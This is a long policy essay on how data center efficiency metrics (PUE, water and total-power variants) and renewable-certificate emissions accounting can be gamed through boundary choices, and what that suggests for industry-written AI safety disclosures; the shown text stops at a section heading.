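# What gamed data center efficiency metrics teach about industry-defined AI safety disclosures

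## How a reported measure can improve when the thing it stands for does not

Data centers, which house computer servers and the equipment that powers and cools them, use a great deal of electricity. For years, the companies that run them have published figures on how efficiently they use it and how much pollution results. The best-known figure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a data center uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Companies also report emissions figures that depend partly on renewable energy certificates, which are tradable records that someone generated a megawatt-hour of renewable electricity, and some go on to call themselves carbon neutral. The companies, or bodies they helped fund and staff, helped define these measures. Critics have argued that each measure can improve while energy use or emissions do not fall.

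AI companies now publish safety figures. A developer that releases a new model usually issues a system card, which reports the model's safety evaluations, or tests of whether it has a dangerous ability or tends to behave harmfully. Several developers have also written a frontier safety framework, a policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level. For the most part, the company picks the tests and sets the levels itself. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon both run very large data centers and develop AI models, which invites a comparison between data center efficiency metrics and AI safety disclosures. That comparison could mislead, because judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon is very different from calculating a ratio of two meter readings.

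### The parts of a disclosure measure

A disclosure measure is a figure that an organization publishes about itself so that other people can judge it. One example is the share of a railway's trains that arrive on time. The underlying quantity is what passengers want, which is to get where they are going without losing time. Nobody measures that directly, so the railway uses the share of punctual trains as a proxy, because it is easy to count and usually moves with the underlying quantity. The measurement boundary is the rule for what the figure includes, such as whether a train four minutes late counts as on time, whether a cancelled train counts at all, and which stations record arrival times. The railway is the reporter, and the audience is whoever rewards a good figure, such as a ministry that pays a bonus or commuters deciding whether to drive instead.

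If nobody rewards the figure, the railway has little reason to work on the figure rather than on the trains. If the people giving rewards can see only the figure, they will reward both kinds of work equally.

PUE and AI safety evaluations both have these parts. For PUE, the underlying quantity is roughly the energy needed for useful computing, and the boundary determines which equipment counts as computing equipment and which as overhead. For an AI safety evaluation, the underlying quantity is the harm a model might do once people can use it, and the proxy is its score on a test the developer ran, usually before release. The boundary includes choices such as which version of the model the developer tested and with what tools.

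### Four ways to get a better figure

Suppose the railway runs 1,000 trains a week and 800 of them arrive on time, so it reports 80%. A year later it reports 89%. The increase could have quite different causes.

The railway may have made a real improvement by repairing its signals, so that ninety more trains a week now arrive on time and passengers lose less of their day.

The railway may have chosen a more favorable boundary within the rules by changing where it clocks the trains. The timetable leaves some slack before the last stop, so a train that runs late all along the line often makes up the time at the end. If the rules let the railway clock trains only at the last stop, 890 of the same 1,000 trains count as on time, even though none of them runs any differently.

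The railway may have cancelled 100 trains that usually ran late. If the measure's boundary leaves out cancelled trains, the railway now accurately reports that 800 out of 900 trains, or 88.9%, ran on time. The burden has shifted to the people who used to catch the cancelled trains, whose wait for the next one is not counted.

Or a clerk may have written 9:00 in the log beside trains that came in at 9:12, which is false reporting.

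Gaming means improving a reported measure without a matching improvement in the thing it stands for, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. Moving the clock, cancelling the late trains and falsifying the log are all gaming in this sense, though only falsifying the log involves lying. The term also implies no particular motive. A manager who sincerely believes that passengers care about the punctuality figure may cancel trains rather than repair signals, because repairs cost money.

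People confuse these cases because the report shows 89% in each. An auditor who compares the log with the station clocks will catch the clerk, but will find no fault with the cancellations or the choice of station. To tell either of those from repaired signals, a reader needs to know this year's boundary, last year's boundary, and at least one figure from outside the boundary, such as the number of cancelled trains. A railway that repairs its signals and cancels its worst trains in the same year will publish one percentage that combines both effects. Burden shifting can even leave people better off on balance if the uncounted harm is small.

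### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two well-known "laws" describe what happens to measures when they are used as targets. Their original texts make different claims, and neither proves that every target fails, although people often quote them as a single law that does.

Charles Goodhart is a British economist who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy from 1968 to 1985. In 1970 the Bank published work by Goodhart and colleagues that found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money people held and factors such as incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending, since a stable relationship would let it control the money supply through interest rates alone. It lifted the controls in 1971, and within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money (£M3), the Bank's preferred measure. *Whither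 Now?* (Goodhart, 1997) attributes much of this to the policy change itself. Banks were now free to compete for deposits, and they offered such high interest that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed. The relationship held for M1, a narrower measure. Goodhart saw a similar pattern in other developed countries, where the measure that broke down worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen.

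At a 1975 conference in Sydney, Goodhart turned this into a quip, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when the authorities start using it for control. In *Whither Now?* Goodhart words it more strongly, without "tend to", but also calls it a "jocular footnote". The 2018 encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*, also by Goodhart, describes it as a throwaway line based on "just some limited empirical observation". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a 1997 restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

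According to Goodhart, even if a proxy tracked the underlying quantity for years while nobody used it as a target, that is poor evidence that it will keep doing so once somebody does. His claim does not imply that the figure is false, that anyone has cheated, or that the underlying quantity has got worse. In a seldom-quoted part of the encyclopedia entry, Goodhart adds that the authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may hold back when they notice that those they regulate are manipulating the outcome.

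British banking later provided another case of burden shifting. For much of the 1970s, the Bank of England limited how fast banks could add interest-bearing deposits, a control known as the "corset". Banks learned to arrange credit in ways that kept it out of their deposits, and so out of £M3, a measure of the money supply. When the authorities removed the corset in 1980, Goodhart and his colleagues at the Bank forecast that the returning business would raise £M3 by somewhat over 2% in one month. Goodhart records that it rose by nearly 5%, about twice their forecast. Much of that money had presumably existed all along without being counted in £M3.

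In the mid-1970s, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programs, stated a law about quantitative social indicators. The more people use such an indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The first part is close to Goodhart's law, but Campbell's law also covers damage to the work being measured.

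Campbell's police example shows pressure on a measure distorting both the measure and the work it is meant to track. Some American police departments came under pressure to improve their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. One response was to record only the complaints they had solved, which made the statistic unreliable. The pressure also distorted justice, because a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, quite possibly including some that other people had committed. In another example, a schools program in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to particular questions on it. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, and under the letter of the agreement they may have been right.

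Campbell conceded that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. The law is a matter of degree ("the more ... the more"), and Campbell did not hold that every indicator becomes corrupted. Campbell thought some official statistics, such as the census and the cost-of-living index, seemed fairly resistant, and wanted researchers to find out why. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator uncovered what the contractors were doing.

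These laws give readers reason to suspect any figure that brings its reporter a reward. But readers can't use the laws alone to judge a particular figure, or to tell moved clocks from cancelled trains. They also need evidence about the measure itself, starting with who wrote it.

### Who wrote the measures

Of the environmental measures, only PUE came solely from an industry consortium. Renewable energy certificates grew out of US state energy law and voluntary certification programs, and the rules for corporate emissions figures come from a body founded jointly by industry and nonprofit groups.

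The Green Grid, the consortium behind PUE, formally launched in February 2007. eWeek's *Green Grid Plans First Technical Summit* (2007) lists 11 founding members: the chip makers Intel and AMD, the computer makers IBM, Dell, Hewlett-Packard, Sun Microsystems and Rackable Systems, the software companies Microsoft and VMware, and the power and cooling suppliers APC and SprayCool. The industry may not have acted entirely alone, since Spooner (2006), in *Group Aims to Make the Data Center Greener*, reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the nonprofit Alliance to Save Energy also planned to take part. Policymakers and academics can also join, according to The Green Grid's *Join*. But its *About Us* describes the group as "the voice of the industry", and since 2019 it has been an affiliate of a technology trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council. The Green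 Grid openly lists developing efficiency metrics among its purposes, alongside reducing corporate risk "by influencing government regulations". A group with both aims can produce a good metric, but it is not a neutral party.

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol writes the accounting rules that most large companies use to report emissions. In 2023, 97% of the S&P 500 companies that reported to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental disclosures, used the Protocol, according to GHG Protocol's *About Us*. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, an association of companies, founded it in 1998. Its first steering group included both environmental organizations such as WWF and companies such as Shell and Tokyo Electric.

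GHG Protocol has many funders, including large technology companies. Its *Funders* lists Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft as current funders and Amazon as a recent one, but does not give amounts. Microsoft, Walmart, H&M, the accounting firm EY, and government bodies from the United States and the United Kingdom funded the 2015 guidance on Scope 2 emissions (those from generating the electricity, steam, heat or cooling that a company buys). Companies with large electricity bills therefore helped pay for the rules on reporting emissions from purchased electricity, though a list of funders cannot show that any of them shaped a rule.

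Seats on the governing bodies give business more direct influence than donations do. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's 2026 report, *Governing the Greenhouse Gas Protocol*, counts people from business and finance in 5 of the 11 seats on the board that approves standards, and in 8 of the 11 on the steering committee above it. The board has nobody from an environmental group, and the steering committee has nobody from academia. Approval takes two-thirds of the board, or eight votes, so the five business members could not pass a standard alone but could block one if they voted together. The report's author sits on the board and has a formal complaint pending against the Protocol's conduct, but the seat counts rest on members' published biographies.

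There have also been recent complaints about who writes carbon accounting rules. Aronoff's *Did the Forestry Industry Just Get to Write Its Own Emissions Rules?* (2026) reported accusations of industry capture and the resignations of two researchers. A month later, a coalition of civil society organizations published principles for governing corporate standards, including balanced participation and safeguards against conflicts of interest. The World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2026) welcomed the principles.

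The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that AI companies set up in 2023. The Longterm Wiki lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as the founders. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, its board consists of representatives of the member companies, whose fees fund it. Its tasks include identifying best practices and supporting the development of safety standards. In these respects it resembles The Green Grid much more than the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, although one difference is that the Forum says it does not lobby.

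The Green Grid gave the whole industry one ratio, so an operator who wanted a better PUE had to work with a shared definition. The Forum has not given AI developers a single measure like this. Each developer writes its own framework, chooses most of its own tests, runs many of them itself and decides how to describe the results.

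## Power usage effectiveness: what the ratio counts and how it was lowered

Operators share a short definition of PUE, and most disputes about it are about where they put their meters. Christian Belady, a data center engineer, first presented the ratio in April 2006 at a symposium of the Uptime Institute, a data center research and advisory firm. According to *Christian Belady’s history of PUE* (2009), he published a paper on it with Chris Malone later in 2006. The Green Grid took up the ratio in a white paper in February 2007.

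Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment, which includes servers, storage and networking gear. The rest is overhead, mainly cooling and electricity lost as heat during power conversion and distribution. At a PUE of 1.5, a site uses half a kilowatt-hour on overhead for every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computing equipment. At the ideal of 1.0, it would use none. The ratio doesn't measure what the computers do with their electricity, so an idle server's energy counts as computing energy just as a busy server's does.

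### Where the meters go

Electricity passes through several devices on its way to a server. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) uses batteries to keep the servers running through a power cut. Power distribution units then split the supply among the racks. Each device loses some power as heat, so a meter close to the server gives a smaller computing figure, and a higher PUE, than a meter further back.

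The Green Grid's 2012 white paper on PUE defines three levels of measurement. The operator measures computing energy where it leaves the UPS at Level 1, where it leaves the power distribution units at Level 2, and where it enters the computing equipment at Level 3. Suppose a site draws 1,500 kW in total, and the meters at these three points read 1,050, 1,020 and 1,000 kW. Its PUE is then 1.43 at Level 1, 1.47 at Level 2 and 1.50 at Level 3, so the crudest level of measurement gives the best figure.

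To make such differences visible, the 2012 paper adds a subscript to the result. "L1,YM" means a Level 1 figure, averaged over a year, from monthly readings. An operator who advertises a plain "1.2" has left all of that out. (The Green Grid also sorted published results into four classes by how well the operator had documented them.)

Guidance on comparing sites has been less consistent. The 2012 paper notes that The Green Grid did not at first recommend it, because so much about a site's design and operation affects its PUE. But in describing its own 2007 paper, The Green Grid wrote that the metric would let operators "compare the results against other data centers". In Energy Star's *Recommendations for Measuring and Reporting Overall Data Center Efficiency* (2011), a task force of industry bodies and US government agencies said operators could compare sites, with caution, once they had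 checked that factors such as climate and reliability did not explain the difference.

### When PUE and power use move in opposite directions

A site with 1,000 kW of computing load and 500 kW of overhead has a PUE of 1.5. Suppose the operator lets the air in the computer rooms get warmer. The cooling plant draws 50 kW less, but the fans inside the servers speed up to cope with the warmer air and draw 100 kW more, which counts as computing load.

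Suppose instead that the operator of the original site replaces the servers with new ones that do the same work on 600 kW. Overhead also falls, but only to 400 kW, because some of the cooling and power equipment draws about the same power regardless of server load.

| | Computing load (kW) | Overhead (kW) | Total power (kW) | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 1.50 |
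| Warmer air | 1,100 | 450 | 1,550 | 1.41 |
| New servers | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 1.67 |

Warmer air increases the site's power use but improves its reported PUE, while new servers cut power use by a third but make the reported PUE worse. Ranking the three cases by PUE therefore puts the one that uses the most power first and the one that uses the least last.

Babak Falsafi, a computer scientist who heads a Swiss data center efficiency association, described the fan effect in a 2025 post for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects. He estimates that fans use 5% to 15% of a server's power. Running warmer air can still be a legitimate way to save energy, and many operators have done so. If the fans in the example had drawn only 30 kW more, total power would have fallen too.

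A data center's PUE can rise even when its total power use falls. *TUE, a new energy-efficiency metric applied at ORNL's Jaguar* (Patterson, Poole and colleagues, 2013) modeled two data centers with identical buildings, each with 10,000 servers doing the same work. One used ordinary servers that drew about 330 watts each. The other used servers with better fans and power supplies, which drew about 266 watts each. The more efficient servers reduced total site power from 5.3 megawatts (MW) to 4.66 MW but raised PUE from 1.6 to 1.74.

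When an operator replaces old servers and PUE goes up, Patterson and colleagues call the rise a "non-issue", because PUE measures the building and the rise indicates that the cooling has not scaled down with the load. That is a fair answer for an engineer who works there and knows about the new servers, but a customer who sees only that the figure went from 1.6 to 1.74 would draw the wrong conclusion.

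### How operators lowered the figure

As early as June 2009, ITPro Today's *James Hamilton on Improving PUE update from June 2009* (2009) reported "pockets of cynicism" about facilities designed to "game" the standard. The 2011 task force recommendations specify what an operator should count, which makes them convenient for judging what came before and after. They were voluntary, and operators could publish figures without having them checked.

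The simplest way to lower the ratio is to leave some of the power use out of the total. Computer Weekly's *Datacentre PUE*, an article from about 2015, lists operators who omit the power for lighting and offices. This broke the recommendations for stand-alone data centers, under which the total includes everything inside the building, even the lobby and bathrooms. A data center that occupies one floor of an office block may leave out lobbies and elevators that it shares with other tenants, but not the offices of its own staff.

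Operators can also choose when to measure. PUE began as a ratio of power readings at a single moment, which the trade magazine Mission Critical calls a loophole. Because part of the overhead is fixed, the ratio looks best when the servers are busiest. Ian Bitterlin, a consulting engineer, gave Computer Weekly the example of a newly built site whose PUE is 2.5 because it is only 20% full, although the same design would score 1.3 at full load. These numbers fit a site whose overhead is the same at both loads, since 30 units of overhead give a PUE of 1.3 with 100 units of computing and 2.5 with 20.

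Weather also affects the ratio. Google's *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud* lists a campus in Storey County, Nevada, at 1.12 in the first quarter of 2024, 1.22 in the third, and 1.17 over the twelve months to September. An operator who measured only in winter could have advertised 1.12.

The Green Grid closed most of this loophole in 2011, when it switched the metric from momentary power to energy over a full year. After that, presenting a winter reading as a site's PUE violated the guidelines. The task force still allowed full-load readings for all-electric sites without energy meters, through an entry-level "Category 0" based on a snapshot taken at the year's peak load. Under the recommendations, operators could report this snapshot as Category 0 but not as an annual average.

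Computer Weekly describes some operators reporting PUE figures based on their equipment's design efficiency rather than its measured performance. All four of the task force's categories call for meter readings, so these figures do not qualify under any of them.

Another method is to measure one efficient room and let readers assume that the figure covers the whole site. Engineers legitimately use a "partial PUE" to measure one part of a facility. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, reports partial figures of 1.02 to 1.03 for most systems that cool the chips directly with liquid. An operator breaks the rules by advertising a partial figure as the site's PUE, which should cover everything within the data center's boundary. A company can advertise only its newest building without breaking the rules if it says which building it is, although its customers may well be placed in an older one.

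### Moving the line between overhead and computing

The most contested practices leave every meter reading accurate but change whether a piece of equipment counts as computing or overhead. James Hamilton of Amazon Web Services gave an early account of them in *PUE and Total Power Usage Efficiency (tPUE)*. Some suppliers of modular data centers in containers counted all the power entering a container as computing power. The containers often held air conditioners and voltage converters, so this method counted much of the overhead as computing. Hamilton saw PUEs below 1.15 calculated this way, though he thought the containers were quite good designs that did not need this method to look efficient.

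Operators can also report a better PUE immediately by putting a UPS in each rack, because the power the UPS uses then counts as computing, Malcolm Howe, a partner at the engineering firm Cundall, told DatacenterDynamics. "You're just moving it from one side of the line to the other," said Howe, who called this sort of thing "creative accountancy". Both practices breach the 2011 recommendations, which list air conditioners and UPS equipment as overhead and don't allow computing power to be metered any earlier than the UPS output. Hamilton was writing two years before those recommendations, when The Green Grid defined the computing side only as the load "associated with all of the IT equipment", so a container supplier could at least argue that its method fit the definition.

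Fans inside servers draw power through the server's own plug, so even the most accurate of the task force's categories counts them as computing. This is within the rules and benefits everyone who reports PUE, but it can reward inefficient designs. Patterson and colleagues imagine three data centers with the same servers and the same work. One moves air with both building fans and server fans, one with only server fans, and one with only building fans. The site with only server fans will probably have the lowest PUE and the site with only building fans the highest, but nobody can tell which design is best without measuring total energy. The treatment of server fans was the objection to PUE that worried Hamilton most, and he thought the PUE ranking was often the reverse of the true one. Small server fans are inefficient, so an operator who replaces them with large fans at the end of the rack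 saves energy but reports a worse PUE, because the rack fans count as overhead.

Hamilton also pointed out that the ratio depends on the voltage at which a site buys its electricity. The original definition takes total power "as measured at the utility meter", but some sites buy at 115,000 volts, some at about 13,000 and some at 480. A site that buys at high voltage owns the transformers that step it down, so its total includes their losses, whereas the utility bears those losses for a small site that buys at 480 volts. The 2011 recommendations still measured power where the utility hands it over, so the rules continued to allow this advantage.

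### Trading electricity for water

Evaporative cooling removes heat by evaporating water, which takes much less electricity than running a chiller. Pete Hopton, founder of the liquid cooling company Iceotope, told Computer Weekly that many data centers had lowered their PUE from 1.7 to 1.1 this way, and that some of them consumed immense amounts of water. The method is within the guidelines because PUE does not count water.

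It also differs from the methods above because it does save electricity. But it shifts part of the burden to the local water supply, which the ratio does not count. Whether people are better off depends on the place. Power stations use water too, so a data center that saves electricity may save water somewhere else. The local source also matters, since a river in a wet region can spare more water than an aquifer in a desert.

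### How much gaming there was

Nobody seems to have counted how often operators use these methods. The evidence is mostly testimony from people in the industry, who do not name the offenders and often have something to sell. Jason Liggins, who accused "unscrupulous companies" of "cooking the books" in Computer Weekly's article, was chief technology officer of Ark Data Centres, which competed with the companies he accused. Hopton's firm sells an alternative to evaporative cooling. Kevin Read of the IT services firm Capgemini said that pictures operators had put online showed too much cooling equipment for the PUEs they claimed, which is a reasonable ground for suspicion but not a measurement. However, the arithmetic behind each method is easy to check, and several critics independently described the same methods over more than a decade.

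Google gives one indication of how much the boundary matters. It reports an average PUE of 1.10 across its large data centers, covering all seasons and all sources of overhead. It adds that it could claim a PUE of less than 1.06 for its best site under an interpretation of The Green Grid's rules that is common in the industry. A caption on the same page is worded more loosely and could be misread as giving 1.06 as an alternative figure for the whole fleet. Because the two numbers differ in both boundary and site, the gap between them overstates the effect of the boundary alone. One of Google's Oregon sites later reached 1.06 over a full year, according to Google's own published figures.

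Google still deserves some credit for choosing a stricter interpretation when it could have used a looser one, explaining the difference, and publishing quarterly figures for each campus, including the bad quarters. It also had good reason to do so, because with a fleet average close to 1.1, it could be strict and still look better than almost every other operator. Google also leaves new data centers out of the average until they "reach stable operations".

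### The case for PUE

Bitterlin argues that PUE is "neither flawed nor inadequate" and, for what it is meant to represent, "nearly perfect". He blames its bad name on misunderstanding, "deliberate abuse by marketing folks" and how easily an operator can manipulate it. He thinks a site should use PUE only to track its own improvement. Most of the problems above shrink when it is used that way. An engineer who leaves the office lights out of the total every year can still see whether new chillers helped.

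A task force that included The Green Grid gave "measuring and publishing" PUE as the purpose of its 2011 recommendations, so Bitterlin goes too far in telling Computer Weekly that publishing a PUE is "strictly against the rules". He defends PUE as a private tool, with which operators measure, make a change and measure again. Howe agrees with that use, but told DatacenterDynamics that customers now also set PUE requirements when they invite bids. Once a contract depends on the figure, operators that measure it with different boundaries are competing on it, whatever its inventors intended.

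A second defense of PUE is that it got the industry to act. Before 2006, few operators knew how much of their electricity went to cooling. A rough ratio that any manager can calculate from existing meters may save more energy than an exact one that only a few specialists can use. Critics tend to accept this defense. Hamilton called PUE useful, and Patterson and colleagues credit its widespread use for the progress in data center infrastructure. The best evidence for this defense is the change in average PUE.

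### The average since 2007

The Uptime Institute has asked operators for their PUE since 2007. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.98 in 2011 and 1.65 in 2014. It changed little after that. The average was 1.58 in 2018, rose to 1.67 in 2019, and gradually fell to 1.52 by 2026.

Operators report these figures themselves, and the sample changes from year to year, so gaming may explain some of the early decline, but probably not most of it. A site with a PUE of 2.5 uses 150 units of energy on overhead for every 100 on computing. To report 1.65 without saving any energy, its operator would have to relabel about a third of that overhead as computing or leave more than half of it out of the total. Lights and offices use far less than that. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the decline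 to ordinary engineering, such as warmer supply air, barriers between hot and cold air, better cooling controls and more efficient motors. These were all fairly cheap, and by about 2014 most operators who wanted them had them.

The same arithmetic is less reassuring for the later years, because relabeling an eighth of the overhead would be enough to take a site from 1.65 to 1.52. There is no sign that this happened, and the survey attributes the slow decline to new buildings, which routinely reach 1.3 or better where the design and climate suit. But as a figure approaches 1.0, a small change of boundary matters more and is harder to tell from a real improvement.

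The plateau results partly from how Uptime calculates its average of 1.52, which gives a small server room from 2005 the same weight as an enormous new campus. When the firm weighted sites by capacity in *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), the average was 1.36, and this weighted figure has improved faster than the unweighted one since at least 2024. The 1.52 is the better guide to how a typical facility performs, and the 1.36 to a typical kilowatt-hour.

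The largest operators are well below both. Trellis' *AI threatens Big Tech’s clean energy agenda* gives fleet averages of 1.09 for Google, 1.14 for Amazon and 1.17 for Microsoft. It also reports that Google's electricity use rose by 37% in 2025, to 43.6 million megawatt-hours. At a PUE of 1.09, overhead is about 8% of the total. Eliminating all of it would have saved Google at most 3.6 million megawatt-hours, less than a third of that year's increase. For a company in this position, PUE now measures something that hardly affects its electricity use.

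### Proposed repairs

Hamilton's remedy was tPUE, or "total power usage efficiency", which fixes where both meters go. Operators measure total power at about 13,000 volts, before any UPS, and a site that buys power at a lower voltage adds the transformer loss that the manufacturer states. Only power that reaches chips, disks and similar components counts as computing. Fans, power supplies and voltage regulators count as overhead wherever they are, so operators gain nothing by moving them.

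The second meter is hard to place because the last voltage regulators are often on the circuit board, right beside the chips they feed. Hamilton suggested measuring the current in the wires to the board and subtracting losses using the manufacturer's efficiency figures, but conceded that those figures would often be too favorable for a server in normal use. Some readers commented that simplicity was the whole point of PUE. Hamilton answered that, without a fixed definition, a site with a PUE of 1.2 might be less efficient than one at 1.35.

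Patterson and colleagues reached nearly the same place four years later by splitting the job in two. Their IT-power usage effectiveness (ITUE) works like a PUE for the inside of a server. It is the energy that enters the computing equipment divided by the energy that reaches its computing components. Multiplying it by PUE gives total-power usage effectiveness (TUE):

TUE = PUE × ITUE = total energy used by the data center ÷ energy that reaches the computing components

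The energy entering the servers cancels out of TUE, so TUE doesn't depend on whether a fan is inside or outside the server's casing. In their model of 10,000 servers, ITUE is 1.67 for the ordinary servers and 1.34 for the efficient ones, while TUE is 2.67 and 2.33 respectively. TUE therefore ranks the two sites in the same order as their total power does.

They then tried it on Jaguar, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In January 2011 its cabinets drew an average of 5,260 kW, and the power supplies inside them put out 4,210 kW. The machine had no meters beyond that point. Manufacturers often knew how much power the remaining converters lost but treated the numbers as proprietary, so the team used public information on other supercomputers to estimate that the converters were 84% efficient. That left about 3,536 kW for computing, which gave an ITUE of 1.49 and,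 with the building's PUE of 1.25, a TUE of 1.86. An ordinary operator will find TUE even harder to measure than a national laboratory did. Companies that rent space to other firms often know little about the servers inside it, which is one reason DatacenterDynamics gives for TUE's slow adoption.

Like PUE, TUE oddly gets worse when an operator installs chips that use less power and changes nothing else, as the paper that introduced TUE acknowledges.

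Water usage effectiveness (WUE), which The Green Grid published in 2011, is the liters of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of computing electricity. Operators can report it beside PUE to show whether they lowered PUE by using more water. Its boundary is also unclear. "Uses" can mean all the water a site withdraws or only the part it does not return, most of which evaporates. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* reports that companies almost never make clear how much of the water is recycled wastewater. Of the twenty largest operators, which the review covered, seven published no WUE. Amazon Web Services, which funded the work, had the lowest WUE of those that did. The researchers say they kept full editorial independence, but they relied on the companies' own figures.

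None of these measures shows how much useful computing a data center does for the energy it uses, which is what most people would want to know. Belady himself proposed such a measure as PUE's long-term successor. Members at the early Green Grid meetings put forward a list of candidates and voted on them, but none came near adoption, according to Uptime Institute's *Is this the data center metric for the 2030s?* (2025). The obstacle is defining "useful", because a web search, a bank transfer and a weather simulation have no common unit, and any unit that someone picks will favor some kinds of work over others.

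Server utilization, the share of a server's capacity in use, would be a partial substitute, and servers already record it. Falsafi puts it at only 12% to 18% for typical users of rented space and cloud services, which suggests that raising it could save more than improving the cooling. Yet in Uptime's 2026 survey, 37% of operators collected it for sustainability purposes, while 53% collected water use and 79% collected PUE. PUE needs only two readings, both of which the operator can take. Customers and regulators also ask for it, and it is now part of European law. ITPro's *Nvidia thinks it's time to start measuring data center efficiency* quotes Belady's later remark that the metric has "run its course", with modern data centers at around 1.2.

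## Renewable energy certificates: emissions figures that depend on what a company buys

A data center with an excellent PUE can still run on electricity from coal. To find out whether it does, a reader has to look at the company's Scope 2 emissions, which come from the energy it buys. Large companies usually publish two versions of this figure, and for a big data center operator the two can differ by millions of tonnes for the same buildings in the same year. The difference comes mainly from contracts and certificates, which a company can buy without changing how its data centers run.

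### How a certificate works

Once electricity from a wind farm reaches the grid, it mixes with power from every other plant, and nobody can trace it to a particular customer. Renewable energy certificates (RECs) therefore separate the right to claim renewable electricity from the electricity itself. A generator receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour (MWh) of renewable electricity it delivers to the grid, and according to S&P Global, only the certificate's owner may claim to be using that electricity. A registry tracks who owns each certificate. A certificate can be sold several times, but once an owner uses it to back a claim, the registry retires it so that nobody can sell it or claim it again.

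The wind farm can therefore sell its electricity and its certificates separately, and a certificate sold without the electricity is called "unbundled". A company in Ohio can take ordinary power from its local utility, much of it from gas and coal, and buy unbundled certificates from a Texas wind farm that has been running for ten years. EPA's *Green Power Pricing* calls this simpler than other ways of buying green power, and American buyers can shop nationwide for the cheapest certificates.

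A power purchase agreement ties the buyer to a particular project for years, often starting before the project is built. In a physical agreement, the buyer takes both the electricity and the certificates. In a financial one, the buyer takes only the certificates and guarantees the project a price. Suppose a buyer and a wind farm sign a financial agreement at $30 per MWh. The wind farm sells its electricity on the open market. When the market price is $22, the buyer pays the wind farm the missing $8, and when it is $37, the wind farm pays the buyer the extra $7. The wind farm earns $30 either way, and a bank will lend against that steady income.

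The important difference between purchases is additionality, which means causing clean generation or an emission cut that would not otherwise have happened. A long contract signed before construction may decide whether a wind farm gets built, while paying an existing wind farm that would run anyway probably changes nothing. But the type of contract is only a rough guide to additionality. A developer may sign a purchase agreement for a project it would have built anyway, and some companies commit years in advance to buying unbundled certificates from plants still under development.

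American buyers have been moving toward longer commitments. Unbundled certificates dominated voluntary sales in 2013, but power purchase agreements overtook them for the first time in 2023 (O'Shaughnessy, Jena and Salyer, 2025, *Status and Trends in the U.S. Voluntary Power Market*). Customers voluntarily bought about 315 million MWh of renewable power in 2024, or 8% of US retail electricity sales (Jena, 2025, *Voluntary Energy Markets*).

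### Two figures for the same electricity

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's original corporate standard gave companies much freedom in how they treated certificates. Some subtracted them from their emissions and others did not, so readers could not compare the totals. The Protocol's 2015 Scope 2 Guidance required companies operating where certificates or similar contracts exist to report two figures, one that reflects these purchases and one that does not.

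Under the location-based method, a company multiplies its electricity use by the local grid's average emissions per MWh, regardless of any certificates it buys. Under the market-based method, it counts zero emissions for every MWh it can match with a renewable certificate or contract. For the rest, it should use the grid's "residual mix", which is the average after removing the renewable power that other buyers have claimed.

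Many places have no published residual mix, so companies there use the ordinary average. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) describes using residual mixes in Europe and ordinary averages elsewhere. Using the ordinary average counts some wind power twice, because the certificate's owner claims it and the average that other companies use includes it too. Bjørn, Gebara and Brander (2025) complain that people often confuse this double counting with two other flaws in the rules, which allow certificates that lack additionality and certificates from places that could not have delivered power to the buyer.

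The 2015 guidance requires certificates to come from the same market as the electricity use they cover, and from roughly the same period. In practice, the whole United States is one market and the period is about a year, although a proposed revision would shorten the period to an hour.

A data center that uses 100,000 MWh in a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh has location-based emissions of 40,000 tonnes. If its operator buys and retires 100,000 certificates, its market-based emissions are zero.

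| | Electricity used (MWh) | Certificates retired | Location-based (tonnes) | Market-based (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purchases | 100,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Unbundled certificates from an old wind farm | 100,000 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Agreement that gets a new wind farm built | 100,000 | 100,000 | about 40,000 | 0 |
| Consumption doubles, all unbundled certificates | 200,000 | 200,000 | 80,000 | 0 |

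(For simplicity, the first row uses the ordinary grid average for both methods.)

Neither column distinguishes the old wind farm from the new one. The market-based figure stays at zero even if consumption doubles, as long as the operator buys enough certificates to cover it. If the operator instead cut consumption by a tenth, its location-based figure would fall to 36,000 tonnes, but its market-based figure would still be zero.

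The operator can bring its market-based figure to zero cheaply. Barraza and Sequera (2025), in *Interest in future vintages grows in US voluntary REC market*, give an August 2025 price of $2.10 for a current-year certificate from a Texas generator other than a solar farm. At that price, the operator pays $210,000, or $5.25 for each tonne removed from the market-based figure. The seller 3Degrees' *U.S. Renewable Energy Certificates* lists 2026 wind or solar certificates at $1.87 each in bulk, so the low price is not limited to one week or one state. By the EPA's account, certificates sold for less than $0.35 in 2016, when the same operator could have removed all 40,000 tonnes for under $35,000.

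### Whether certificates cut emissions

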